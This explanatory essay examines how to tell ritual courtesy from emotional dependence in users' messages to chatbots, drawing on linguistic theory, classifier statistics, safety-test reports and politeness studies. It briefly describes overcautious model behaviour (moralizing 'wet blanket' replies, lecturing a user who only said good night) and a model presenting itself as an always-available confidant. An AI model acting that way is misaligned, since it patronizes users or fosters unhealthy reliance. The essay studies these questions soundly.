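# Telling social ritual from emotional reliance in conversations with AI

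## What the problem is and who faces it

People often extend everyday courtesies to AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer in ordinary language. They say hello, thank the program for its help and wish it good night. Linguists call such talk phatic, meaning that it mainly serves to open, maintain or close contact, or to show goodwill, rather than to pass on information. Some people also turn to a chatbot for comfort and for help in managing their feelings. This emotional reliance is not harmful in itself, but it becomes emotional overreliance, or unhealthy dependence, if it is compulsive, shuts out other people or damages a person's autonomy. A friendly message to a chatbot can have the same wording whether it comes from habit or dependence.

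Two people can send a chatbot the same message, "Thanks, you're the best. Good night, love you," for different reasons. An accountant sends it after two hours of work on a tax spreadsheet. She ends most of her phone calls in much the same words and soon forgets the message. It is ritual warmth, friendly words that follow a social convention. A man sends the same message because he cannot sleep until he has sent it and had an answer. Last week he tried to go to bed without the exchange, lay awake until three, and got up to type it. He has also stopped calling the friend he used to talk to in the evenings.

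Anyone who has to interpret the message can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is when they take ordinary courtesy for a sign of emotional reliance. The accountant says thank you and may get a paragraph on the value of human friendship, or a safety system may flag her account. A false negative is when they miss real reliance because it looks like courtesy. The man may get a cheerful "Sleep well!" for the fortieth night in a row without the system registering the repetition.

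### Who has to interpret the message

The model that writes the reply works from the text of the current conversation and, depending on the product and the user's settings, may also have some notes from earlier ones. This is probably enough for the accountant, since two hours of tax formulas come before the good-night. But the man may open a new conversation every evening, which leaves the model with only eight words. The model can ask him a question, which someone reading the logs later can't do, but it has to reply immediately.

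Some products let the model draw on more than the current conversation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for its model GPT-6 Astra, describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines safety signals from across conversations. OpenAI tested it on simulated conversations about self-harm and violence, where the user's intent is usually not clear from any single message.

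A monitor is an automated system, separate from the replying model, that reads conversations to detect risks. It can cover many conversations by the same person, and sometimes it can see when they took place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions automated tools that compare a series of conversations to detect dangers too faint to notice in one exchange. The summary that mentions them is mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a monitor for unhealthy dependence would also need to compare conversations. For example, it could detect that someone has said good night to a chatbot at one in the morning forty times, a pattern that no single conversation would show. Even so, the monitor has only what people type and when they type it. If a man has stopped calling a friend, the logs won't show it unless he mentions it, and a night nurse who says good night to the chatbot at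 the end of every shift would leave a very similar record.

Researchers can sometimes survey users as well as analyze their conversations. For *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The process returned only the classifications, so no human read the conversations. The team also surveyed selected users and compared their answers with features of their conversations. Among very heavy users of the voice mode, a small group used it largely for emotionally expressive exchanges, and they were significantly more likely to agree with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend."

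In the other half of the project, the MIT team ran a four-week randomized trial with nearly 1,000 participants, who reported on their loneliness, their contact with real people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot and any problematic use of it. A researcher with that kind of access could ask the man how he sleeps. But OpenAI acknowledges that people may not report their feelings accurately and that the classifiers may miss important nuances. The project also covered only conversations in English with adults in the United States. Survey results describe groups of users, usually months later, so they can't help the man tonight.

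### How a classifier works

To analyze millions of conversations, monitors and researchers depend on classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. People usually build a classifier from examples. Suppose that two people read 1,000 messages to a chatbot and label each one "ritual" or "possible dependence". They follow an annotation scheme, which is a set of written definitions and rules for applying them. They label "Cheers, that fixed it, night!" as "ritual" and "I can't sleep until you've said good night" as "possible dependence". A training program then looks for the features that go with each label and gives each feature a weight.

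A very simple classifier might use phrases as its features and give each one a weight. "Thanks" might get −2 because it occurred mostly in ritual messages, "good night" 0 because it occurred equally in both kinds, "love you" +1.5 and "can't sleep" +3. The classifier adds up the weights and flags any message whose total is above a threshold, here zero. The accountant and the man sent the same message, which totals −2 + 0 + 1.5 = −0.5, so it passes as ritual. That is correct for the accountant but not for the man. Lowering the threshold to −1 would flag both of them, which would be correct only for the man. No weights or threshold can classify both correctly, because the input is the same. To separate them, the classifier needs more information, such as the rest of the conversation or the history of use.

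Real systems are far more flexible than this. Many developers now skip the phrase weights and instead give a large language model a written description of the category and instructions to apply it. OpenAI uses other language models in this way to grade its own models' replies. Someone still has to write the description and check the results against human judgment.

That check begins with the humans. If two careful people who read the same messages cannot settle on the same labels, the classifier has nothing firm to learn from. Agreement measures how often they do. Suppose that two annotators label the same 100 messages, that each marks ten as possible dependence, and that they give the same label to 90. Ninety percent sounds good. But two people who each handed out ten such labels at random would agree on about 82 messages anyway, because nearly everything is "ritual" (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1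 = 0.82). A statistic called kappa removes this chance component:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator marked ten messages as possible dependence, but only five of the ten were the same, so the lower figure better reflects their agreement here.

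Published agreement rates are often not corrected for chance. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether the model's replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable. OpenAI does not give the proportion of replies that the clinicians approved. If it was about half, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be roughly 0.4 to 0.55. The clinicians were also rating replies rather than judging whether a given user was dependent, which may be harder.

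Recall and precision also measure how well the finished classifier works. Recall is the share of dependent users that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged users who are actually dependent. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all examined users who have an unhealthy dependence. For example, a classifier that flags 80% of dependent users and mistakenly flags 5% of everyone else could be run on three groups of 10,000 people.

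| Base rate | Dependent users | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 8 | about 500 | under 2% |

The classifier and its recall are the same in every row. A developer who tests it on a group of users, half dependent and half not, will report the figure in the top row. But among ordinary users, most of the people it flags will be like the accountant. OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week is close to the rate in the bottom row. The company compares the problem to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It adds that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives.

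### Emotional reliance as a standard safety test

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests it runs on new models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm. For this purpose it wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing such conversations and good and bad replies. The taxonomy distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning use, such as signs that a user is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, therefore now has to define in writing when friendliness becomes a problem, and it trains and scores its models by that definition.

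OpenAI introduced the test in an addendum to the GPT-5 safety report, defining it as a check that the model produces nothing its policies disallow in connection with "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". It then included the test in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that this report offered "vanishingly little detail" beyond category names such as "emotional reliance".

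OpenAI still reported its test for emotional reliance in 2026, but in a changed form. The GPT-5.6 card of July moves it from the main table of disallowed content to a group of tests with simulated users. In these tests, a program plays a user through a long conversation and adapts to what the model writes. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, scored 0.953, above its predecessor GPT-5.5 (0.915) but below the older GPT-5.4 (0.985). OpenAI warns that it built these conversations to be difficult and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. By September, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had improved on Sol in the same kind of test. The Astra card also reports emotional reliance separately for users under 18, to whom stricter limits apply.

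These scores measure the model's replies. The designers made the simulated user a hard case, so the test shows whether the model replies acceptably to someone who may be dependent, but it shows much less about whether the model can tell that person from the accountant. A model that answered every "love you" with a reminder about human friends might lose no points. OpenAI separately checks for needless refusals and judgmental caveats, but it describes that check in terms of legitimate requests, and a user saying good night isn't really requesting anything.

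Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, groups these problems differently. Its post on user well-being concentrates on suicide and self-harm, and on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. The mental health tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, cover suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. Emotional reliance has no separate test there, but it comes up briefly in the review of conversations about eating disorders. The reviewers found Mythos 5.1 less likely than its predecessor to promise unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant. They considered this an improvement, partly because it may lead users to consider other sources of support.

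The same card reports something closer to a test for the opposite mistake. Anthropic ran the model through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a second model scored its conduct on several dozen scales. The scales include warmth, support for the user's autonomy, and "wet blanket", which measures an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone. A model that answered the accountant's good-night with a lecture should do badly on the "wet blanket" scale. Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on both that scale and warmth.

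## What linguists mean by ritual talk

A grader who scores a model on a scale such as "wet blanket" has to know which friendly remarks need only a friendly answer. Linguists, anthropologists and sociologists have worked on that question for about a century, mostly by studying face-to-face and telephone conversations. They agree that much everyday talk does something other than inform, but disagree about what it does and how much the words themselves matter.

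### Bonds made by talking

The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski coined the term "phatic communion" in a 1923 essay, which also appears in his *Magic Science and Religion and Other Essays* (1948). "Phatic" comes from a Greek word for "spoken". Malinowski had lived among the Trobriand Islanders of the western Pacific, and he begins with a fishing party on a coral lagoon, where the men call out "Pull in" and "Let go". Each call is part of the work, so someone who has never handled the nets can hardly follow. He then turns to people chatting at a village fire after the day's tasks, and asks why they speak when their words are not part of any job.

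Malinowski argues that people exchange phrases like "Nice day to-day" because they need company. They want others around them, and another person's silence alarms them because someone who won't speak may be an enemy. Speaking removes the alarm. The phrase itself tells the hearer nothing new, coordinates no work and expresses no real thought. Malinowski also rejects the idea that such phrases create a shared feeling. He thinks the feeling is usually missing, and that when people express sympathy, one side is only pretending. On his account the exchange itself creates the tie, so the speakers could discuss each other's health instead of the weather to the same effect. Malinowski wrote about "savages", a term that has aged badly, but he made the same claim about European drawing rooms.

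The blog post *Functions of phatic communion* (2015) quotes a story about the writer Dorothy Parker that the phonetician John Laver retold in a 1975 chapter. Parker was bored at a party, and told each acquaintance who asked how she was, "I've just killed my husband with an axe, and I feel fine." She used a small-talk voice, and they smiled, nodded and moved on. The story may not be true, but it illustrates Malinowski's point. It also shows that the listeners relied on her tone and the occasion. A chatbot reading the sentence as text would have only the words, and would probably take them seriously.

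Malinowski's premise that silence alarms people is weaker than the rest of his account. The blog's Estonian author quotes an American psychologist who often saw Estonians eat together and barely speak, though they were neither depressed nor angry. The anthropologist Dell Hymes reported that the Chinook of the Columbia River did not talk when nothing needed saying. Malinowski allowed for national differences but kept his general rule. If silence does not alarm people everywhere, fear of it can't fully explain small talk, although exchanging words might still create a bond for some other reason.

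### Six things a message can do

In his 1960 paper *Linguistics and Poetics* (1987 reprint), the linguist Roman Jakobson gave "phatic" a different meaning. He identified six things that any act of communication needs: a sender, a receiver, something to talk about, a message, a code both sides know, and a contact between them. He then distinguished six functions of language, according to which of these a message is mainly concerned with.

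| Main concern | Function | What a user might type to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The sender | Emotive | "Ugh, I hate this spreadsheet." |
| The receiver | Conative | "Rewrite the second paragraph." |
| The subject | Referential | "The invoice came to $340." |
| The contact | Phatic | "Hello? Are you still there?" |
| The code | Metalingual | "What do you mean by 'accrual'?" |
| The message itself | Poetic | "Bye-bye, AI!" |

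An emotive message expresses the sender's attitude. A sender uses a conative message to get something from the receiver, and a request such as "Rewrite the second paragraph" is neither true nor false. People use the metalingual function to check that they mean the same thing by a word. A message has a poetic function when the sound or shape of its words matters in its own right. Jakobson's example is the campaign slogan "I like Ike", and "Bye-bye, AI!" has some of the same appeal.

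Jakobson calls messages phatic when they open, prolong or end communication, check that the channel works, or make sure that the other person is listening. His examples include "Hello, do you hear me?" and the "um-hum" of someone on the other end of a telephone line. These messages have little to do with fellowship. A technician who says "testing, testing" into a microphone uses language phatically in Jakobson's sense, but need not feel friendly toward the audience. Jakobson also says that talking birds share this function and that infants acquire it before any other.

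He also holds that almost every message has more than one function. Messages differ in which function dominates and how the others rank. "Thanks, you're the best. Good night, love you" closes the conversation, but it also expresses an attitude and perhaps invites an answer. The closing probably dominates for the accountant, who uses the same words at the end of most phone calls, while the request for an answer may dominate for the man who can't sleep without a reply. Jakobson's scheme can describe that difference, but it gives no procedure for finding the dominant function when the wording is the same.

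Speakers often signal by tone of voice whether a phrase is ritual. An actor from Stanislavsky's theater in Moscow told Jakobson that the director had once asked him to make forty different messages from the phrase "This evening" by changing only his expression. Jakobson had the actor repeat the exercise for a recording, this time with about fifty situations the actor imagined, and Moscow listeners understood most of the messages correctly. Typing removes nearly all of this information, though users can restore some of it with punctuation, spelling or emoji.

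### Contact without fellowship

Malinowski and Jakobson used "phatic" for two different things, and many later writers have conflated them. In his 2021 encyclopedia entry *Phatic, the*, the linguistic anthropologist Charles Zuckerman distinguishes "communion phaticity", talk that builds rapport, from "contact phaticity", the ways people open, test, maintain or break a connection. A user who types "Are you still there?" at a frozen chatbot is testing the connection, while one who remarks on the weather halfway through a working conversation already has a connection and may be building a little rapport.

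Contact can also be unfriendly. Zuckerman's *Phatic Violence?* (2016) studies gamblers in Laos who play pétanque, a game in which players throw metal balls at a target. They talk at their opponents to distract them. This depends on contact, since the opponents have to hear the talk, but nobody intends it to make friends. Zuckerman also criticizes some influential social media researchers for assuming that people who keep in touch online are being sociable. The same mistake is easy to make with chatbots, because a record of nightly conversations, like the night nurse's good-nights, is evidence only of contact.

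Zuckerman concedes that nobody can completely separate contact from what people take it to mean. Someone who stops a stranger in the street to chat may be being friendly or harassing them, and the contact alone does not show which. He still thinks the distinction helps, because it keeps researchers from assuming what the contact means.

He also objects to the idea that phatic talk carries no information. That is true only on a narrow view of information, which counts what the words literally describe but not what they convey about the speakers. Scholars who hold this view, he says, have used "phatic" as a "residual, catch-all category" for anything that looks redundant, patterned or empty. What counts as phatic also varies. Malinowski's phatic communion includes gossip, while EBSCO's reference article *Phatic Communication* excludes gossip because it can spread ill will.

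A developer could repeat this mistake by sorting requests, facts and obvious distress into other categories and defining ritual as whatever is left. That would include both the accountant's thanks and the man's good-night, in which he asks for nothing, reports nothing and mentions no distress.

### What people learn from a greeting or a farewell

Laver thought Malinowski had dismissed the words too quickly. He divided an encounter into an opening, a middle and a closing, and observed that stock phrases cluster at the two ends, where people have to manage their relationship as well as the conversation. Each person shows the other how they see that relationship by the phrase they choose.

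Some remarks are neutral, while others concern the speaker or the hearer. *Teaching to be phatic*, a paper that builds on Laver's categories, gives "Wintry morning again" as a remark about the setting and "Hot work, this" as one about the people present. Anyone can mention the weather to anyone, but commenting on the hearer's affairs is more of a liberty. Laver associated such comments with superiors speaking to subordinates, and he expected subordinates to keep to remarks about themselves. A listener who knows these conventions can learn from even trivial remarks what rank a speaker is claiming.

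Laver also noticed that people don't usually make small talk when they buy a railway ticket or sit down in a lecture, because everyone already knows their role. He concluded that people who do make small talk are often still working out how to treat each other, looking for what the sociologist Erving Goffman called a "working consensus". If this carries over to chatbots, someone who hasn't decided whether the chatbot is a tool or company has more reason to make small talk than someone who only wants a train time. That is conjecture, though, and a greeting may be just habit.

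At the end of an encounter, people reassure each other that the relationship will last until they next meet. "See you next week" refers to another meeting, and *au revoir* and *auf Wiedersehen* literally do too, but the English "goodbye" does not. A French speaker can therefore promise to return just by using the ordinary word for goodbye. A classifier that treated every mention of a next time as a sign of attachment would flag politeness more often in some languages than in others.

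Goffman developed the point about relationships in *Relations in Public* (1971). He called greetings and farewells access rituals, because a greeting marks the start of a period when people are more available to each other and a farewell marks its end. People adjust the ritual to how long they have been apart. They make a fuss over a friend who has been abroad for a year, and nod to a colleague they pass for the third time that morning. Goffman also thought that a warm farewell compensates in advance for the separation.

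People expect these rituals, so they notice when one is missing. Someone who walks past an acquaintance without a greeting acts as if the other person were not there, which English speakers used to call "cutting" somebody. A user who closes a chatbot's window without saying goodbye has probably not snubbed anyone. But if he feels that he owes the chatbot a good-night, and worries after forgetting it, he is applying the rules of a relationship between people, even if the wording of his message doesn't show it.

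### How people end a conversation

*Opening up Closings*, a 1973 paper by the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks, explains how people coordinate a goodbye, using recordings mostly of telephone calls. It starts from a basic rule of conversation, that when one person finishes speaking, another may begin. That rule alone never ends a conversation. If one person simply stops talking, the other wonders whose turn it is or takes the silence for anger. The two have to stop at the same point, and each has to know that the other is stopping too.

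Two people on the phone end their conversation in steps. At the end of a topic, one of them says "We-ell" or "O.K.", which takes up a turn without adding anything and gives the other a chance to raise something new. If the other person also says only "O.K.", they can begin to close, and then they exchange goodbyes. Both goodbyes are needed because the second shows the first speaker that the other person has understood and agrees to stop. A caller who says "goodbye" and hangs up without leaving room for a reply sounds angry or brusque. Schegloff and Sacks call two-part units such as paired goodbyes, or a question and its answer, adjacency pairs.

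The same words can serve different purposes depending on where they occur in a conversation. "Thank you" and "O.K." can be part of a farewell, but they also occur mid-conversation, so the words alone don't identify a farewell. In one call, a man tells a woman who is about to go out to dinner to get her clothes on and collect some of the free food. She says "Okay", and they say goodbye. Grammatically, he has given an order and she has obeyed, but she has agreed only to end the call. Anyone who read the two sentences out of sequence would misunderstand both. In *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) read a chatbot transcript in a similar way, looking at what each turn does without assuming inner states on either side.

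Conversations can continue after the speakers have started to close them. In one recording, two people have nearly finished arranging a visit when one says she has something terrible to tell, and it turns out that somebody has died. In another call, one person says "bye bye" and, after a pause of about a second, the other says "Hello?" and explains that she had nothing particular to say but "didn't feel like hanging up". The farewell was ordinary, and a transcript that stopped at "bye bye" would not show her wish for more contact. Friends do this too, and one instance is not a sign of dependence.

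Schegloff and Sacks did not mean their account to cover all talk. People who share an office or a living room can start and stop talking without greetings or goodbyes, which Schegloff and Sacks call a "continuing state of incipient talk". Talking to a chatbot is in some ways more like this than like a telephone call. A user can stop in the middle of an exchange and continue the next day without leaving anyone wondering about the silence. A farewell is therefore not needed to coordinate the end of the conversation, and a user who types one must have some other reason, even if it is only habit.

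Farewell customs also vary by culture. Ameka (1999), in *‘Partir, c’est mourir un peu’*, describes cultures ranging from those with apparently no recognizable closing phase to those with elaborate routines for taking leave. A long, affectionate farewell could be exceptional from one user and the bare minimum from another, so a monitor based on English telephone manners would misjudge some users of both kinds.

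### When the question is a real one

Malinowski grouped the Melanesian greeting "Whence comest thou?" with "Nice day to-day", as if neither was meant to get information. The linguistic anthropologist Alessandro Duranti took a different view of a similar Samoan greeting, "Where are you going?" In *Universal and Culture-Specific Properties of Greetings* (1997), he describes how people who greet a passer-by this way expect an answer, and the passer-by has to account for being out. The passer-by can answer vaguely, for example by mentioning an errand, but the asker can tell that the answer is vague. The exchange is both a greeting and an inquiry, and it lets neighbors keep an eye on each other.

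Duranti needed a definition of a greeting that did not depend on empty content. He proposed six criteria, which Indiana University's *Criteria for identifying greetings across languages* also lists:

- It comes near the boundary of an encounter.
- It establishes that the parties perceive each other.
- It has the form of an adjacency pair.
- Its form and content are relatively predictable.
- It implicitly sets up a unit of interaction in time and space.
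- It picks out the other party as a distinct being worth recognizing.

A greeting can be a question even when its wording is predictable. UCLA's *Important Concepts for the Analysis of Greetings* gives an example from Kasigau, a Bantu language of southern Kenya, in which one speaker asks "have you woken (well)?" and the other answers "I have woken (well)." The answer is conventional, but someone who had slept badly could presumably say so.

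A user who types "hi" to a chatbot follows most of this pattern, and the chatbot completes the pair by returning the greeting. The last criterion is harder to apply because the user greets the program the way people greet someone worth recognizing, but may attach no more importance to the greeting than to the word "Dear" at the top of a letter to the tax office.

English has its own partly ritual question, "How are you?" Coupland, Coupland and Robinson (1992), in *How are you?*, examined how elderly patients answered it when their health was also the topic of conversation. In a corridor, people usually answer "Fine, thanks." When the conversation is about someone's health, the question can also be a request for a medical report. The patients' answers moved between the two. To take an invented example, a patient might say, "Oh, not too bad, considering." This is a conventional reply, but it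 also gives the interviewer a chance to ask for more. If the interviewer says "Good" and moves on, the exchange stays a ritual, but if the interviewer asks "Considering what?", the patient can talk about her hip.

Coupland and colleagues therefore describe phatic talk as something speakers negotiate rather than a fixed type of talk. In their view, people speak phatically when the relationship matters more to them at that moment than being accurate or getting something done, and this can change from one turn to the next. The same three researchers later recorded consultations at a geriatric outpatient clinic in Britain, where doctors and patients blended social and medical talk in complicated ways before settling into the consultation.

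A chatbot's reply therefore helps determine whether a user's message becomes part of a ritual or the start of a report. If a user writes "Can't complain, good night!" and the model answers "Sleep well!", both have treated the exchange as a ritual. If the model asks how the day went, it invites a report. Someone who later labels the conversation as ritual will be right about what happened, but can't tell from the transcript whether the user would have said more. Still, it would not be sensible for the model to follow up on every hint like "considering". Most people who use a formula want the formula in return, and part of its value is that it lets them decline to discuss their health without being rude.

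### A matter of degree

Vladimir Žegarac and Billy Clark center their account on the idea of degree in *Phatic interpretations and phatic communication* (1999). They use relevance theory, which explains how hearers infer what a speaker means. In this theory, a speaker has two intentions. The informative intention is to make the hearer aware of something, such as that it is raining. The communicative intention is to make the informative intention clear to the hearer, so that she is openly trying to tell him something.

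Hearers usually attend to the content of an utterance. If a woman tells her husband that it is raining, he fetches an umbrella. But if she says the same to a stranger at a bus stop while both are getting wet, he learns nothing about the weather. He can infer only that she chose to speak to him and is well disposed. For Žegarac and Clark, an utterance is phatic to the extent that its main point lies in such conclusions, which depend on the speaker's open attempt to communicate rather than on the content. Vanyan, in *Phatic Communication and Its Pragmatic Functions*, also holds that phatic talk depends on the hearer recognizing the speaker's intention to communicate.

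The same sentence can therefore be more or less phatic depending on context. A user who types "It's raining again" while planning a hike wants the chatbot to change the route. Another user opens with those words every morning and never mentions a plan. She probably just wants to say something and get an answer. A user who is planning a walk and also likes a chat may want both.

This seems to me the right shape for a theory, but it is hard to turn into a measurement.

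Annotators cannot tell from the text how much of an utterance's point lay in its content. They would have to guess, and relevance theory has no unit for comparing two annotators' guesses.

The account does explain why a list of phatic phrases won't work, because "phatic" describes how someone uses words on a particular occasion. "Good night" and "thank you" are likely candidates because their content adds little, but people also use them in other ways, and a remark about rain can serve as a greeting. Fixed phrase weights therefore could not separate the accountant from the man.

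Malinowski argued that people form ties through ritual talk, by exchanging words of little content, and the accountant's "love you" at the end of a phone call may well help keep a family close. An annotator who correctly labels a message as ritual has therefore not ruled out attachment. The man's good-night could have begun as a habit and become something he relies on, without any change in the wording.

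Malinowski added that the bond is not quite equal, because the speaker gets more pleasure from the exchange while the listener waits with some impatience for a turn. They restore the balance by changing roles. A chatbot doesn't need a turn, so a user can keep the more enjoyable role throughout the conversation. Malinowski wrote only about people, and whether users form ties with a program in this way has to be tested. But he thought much polite sympathy was pretense, so his argument depends on the speaker getting a reply, which a chatbot can give at any hour, rather than on the listener's sincerity.

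## Greetings, thanks and farewells addressed to chatbots

Whether small courtesies make people attached to a chatbot depends partly on how often people use them. In surveys, about 70% of users say they are polite to AI, but in records of real conversations, most messages contain no greeting, "please" or "thanks".

People were polite to chatbots before ChatGPT. *How should my chatbot interact?* (2019), a review of research on earlier chatbots, cites several studies with logs of people talking to the programs in polite, human-like ways.

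### How often people do it

In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Each prompt was a single user message, and more than half came from later in a conversation. All came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had made public through share links.

The two linguists call a prompt phatic if it serves mainly a social purpose and doesn't request information or a task, such as "Good morning!" or "I'll see you later". They class every other prompt as a directive, meaning a request, and note whether it contains a politeness marker. Their broad list of markers includes "could you", "hello" and "good job" as well as "please" and "thank you".

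| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purely phatic prompts | 23 of 1,000 (2.3%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |
| Directives with a politeness marker | 158 of 977 (16.2%) | 107 of 984 (10.9%) |
| Either of these | 181 of 1,000 (18.1%) | 123 of 1,000 (12.3%) |

Phatic prompts fell by seven messages, and two samples of this size would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance. The fall in politeness markers is probably not due to chance, but some of it may have little to do with courtesy. Users had also become terser. Requests phrased like "Can you translate this?" dropped from 83 to 51, while fragments such as "to English" and text pasted without any instruction became more common. Someone who shortens "Could you translate this?" to "to English" counts as less polite by this measure, even if their attitude has not changed.

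Šekrst and Karlić read the remaining greetings, thanks and sign-offs as habits carried over from talk between people, not as a sustained attempt to keep up a relationship with ChatGPT. Their best evidence is that these messages tended to be part of an exchange that was otherwise about a task, rather than the whole of a session. This fits habit well, but 39 prompts are a small basis for a claim about motives. The sample also favors their conclusion because people choose which conversations to share, and someone who relies on a chatbot's good-night to fall asleep probably won't publish a link to it.

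Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that shared conversations may not be typical, and they list other limits. ChatGPT gained many users between the two years, so the newcomers may simply be blunter than earlier users. A language model proposed the labels and the authors checked each one, but they calculated no agreement statistic, reasoning that they are trained linguists and settled disagreements by discussion, so nobody knows how often two independent annotators would call the same prompt phatic. The figures also apply only to English. Japanese and Korean speakers express politeness through grammar, so a yes-or-no count of polite words would mean something different in those languages.

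A much larger study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found even less courtesy. A language model labeled users as blunt in 81.5% of 249,834 conversations, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%. "Blunt" here means only that the user made bare requests without softening them or acknowledging the answer, such as typing just "convert this to a table".

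These conversations are a random sample of consumer use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, from April 25 to May 9, 2026. The sample includes free and paying users in many countries, and excludes Claude Code and Claude Cowork, products in which the model works as an agent. The paper is mainly about work, but about a third of the conversations involved no actionable task, and these also received tone labels. The sample probably represents everyday use of a general chatbot fairly well, but it provides little evidence about companion apps, which people open for company.

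The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, so they do not show that politeness halved between 2025 and 2026. Šekrst and Karlić counted prompts, whereas Shao and colleagues used one label per conversation. That difference alone should make the second figure higher, because a conversation offers several chances to be polite. Suppose every conversation has five user prompts and 12.3% of all prompts include a courtesy. If a small group of users was polite in every prompt and nobody else ever was, 12.3% of conversations would include a courtesy. If courtesies were spread randomly across prompts, 48% would (1 − 0.877⁵ ≈ 0.48). The Claude figure, counting polite and deferential users together, is 6%.

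The labeling rule is the most likely reason for the low number. Šekrst and Karlić counted a single "could you" as polite. Shao and colleagues had a model judge how the user addressed the AI in the conversation as a whole, and their instructions did not cover a user who types twenty bare commands and then "thanks!" A model could reasonably label that user blunt. The studies also differ in product, language and year, and the labels may be unreliable. Shao and colleagues tested each labeling instruction on ten conversations from a public dataset and revised it until the model matched their own labels on all ten. Even with ten fresh conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of about one in four. For privacy reasons, they could not read the Claude conversations to check the labels.

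The figures from surveys are far higher. In a December 2024 survey by the publisher Future, 71% of British users and 67% of American users said they were polite to AI, according to TechRadar's *I stopped saying thanks to ChatGPT*. *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) reports almost the same British figure two years later. In a Talker Research poll of 2,000 American office workers who use AI, 86% reported saying "please" and "thank you", but only 27% reported doing so every time.

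Surveys and logs can give different figures for politeness and both be accurate, because surveys measure the share of people who are polite and logs measure the share of polite messages or conversations. If 70% of users were polite in one of every twelve conversations, the rest were never polite, and everyone had the same number of conversations, about 6% of conversations would be polite. Survey respondents may also overstate how polite they are.

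### Where courtesies occur in a conversation

*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) tracked polite words through about 295,000 English conversations held in 2023 on a free website that offered mostly small models. Thanks typically came in the user's last message. "Please" was much more common in the second message than in the first, then declined. This surprised the researchers, because people usually say "please" the first time they ask each other for something.

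The researchers conjecture that users begin as if they were typing into a search engine, and start treating the program more like a person after reading its fluent reply. Part of the rise in polite words after the first message could instead come from later messages being shorter, because the researchers divided the number of polite words in each message by its length. One "please" scores 1/60 in a 60-word opening request but 1/15 in a 15-word follow-up. Thanks could also rise after the first message because users can't thank a chatbot for an answer before getting one.

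An experiment gives better evidence that politeness fades. In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) had 1,684 people complete consecutive text-based tasks with a conversational AI. Participants became less polite as they went on, with a brief recovery at the start of a second task. Their politeness also declined faster than that of people in an existing set of conversations between humans. The brief recovery looks like Goffman's access rituals, in which people mark the start of a new encounter. The comparison with human conversation is weaker evidence than the other findings because those people were doing something else in another setting.

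Averages hide large differences between users. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) examined 30 chats in which people followed a recipe with help from an assistant that a human secretly operated. Sixteen of the cooks were "hyper-efficient" and often typed little more than "next". Six asked many questions and were moderately polite, and seven were regularly polite and appreciative. The politest cook constantly thanked and praised the assistant and apologized for asking about a quantity, but never typed "please", so a count of that word would have missed this person's politeness.

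Two linguists in that project independently labeled the same six chats and agreed perfectly on where users had said thanks, said "please" or given a compliment. This shows only that annotators can recognize a thank-you, not that they would agree on its purpose.

Much of the warmth in these conversations comes from the model. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) compared users' messages with the model's in 15,881 longer English conversations with ChatGPT. The model used clearly more emotional language. Users used very slightly more softening language, which includes hedges, apologies, "please" and thanks. In a comparison set of chats between two people, the speakers used nearly equal amounts of both. A monitor that scored the warmth of a whole transcript would therefore measure the model's warmth more than the user's.

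### Why people are polite to a machine

The best-known explanation for politeness to chatbots, from Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford, is that people apply social rules to computers automatically, even when they know that nobody is there. In the early 1990s, the researchers had participants work with a computer and then rate its performance, either on that computer or on a different one. Participants who used the same computer gave kinder ratings, as if, in the words of *Why It Feels Wrong to Be Rude to AI*, "they didn't want to hurt its 'feelings'." *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats this view, known as "computers are social actors", as a useful starting point for studying politeness to AI.

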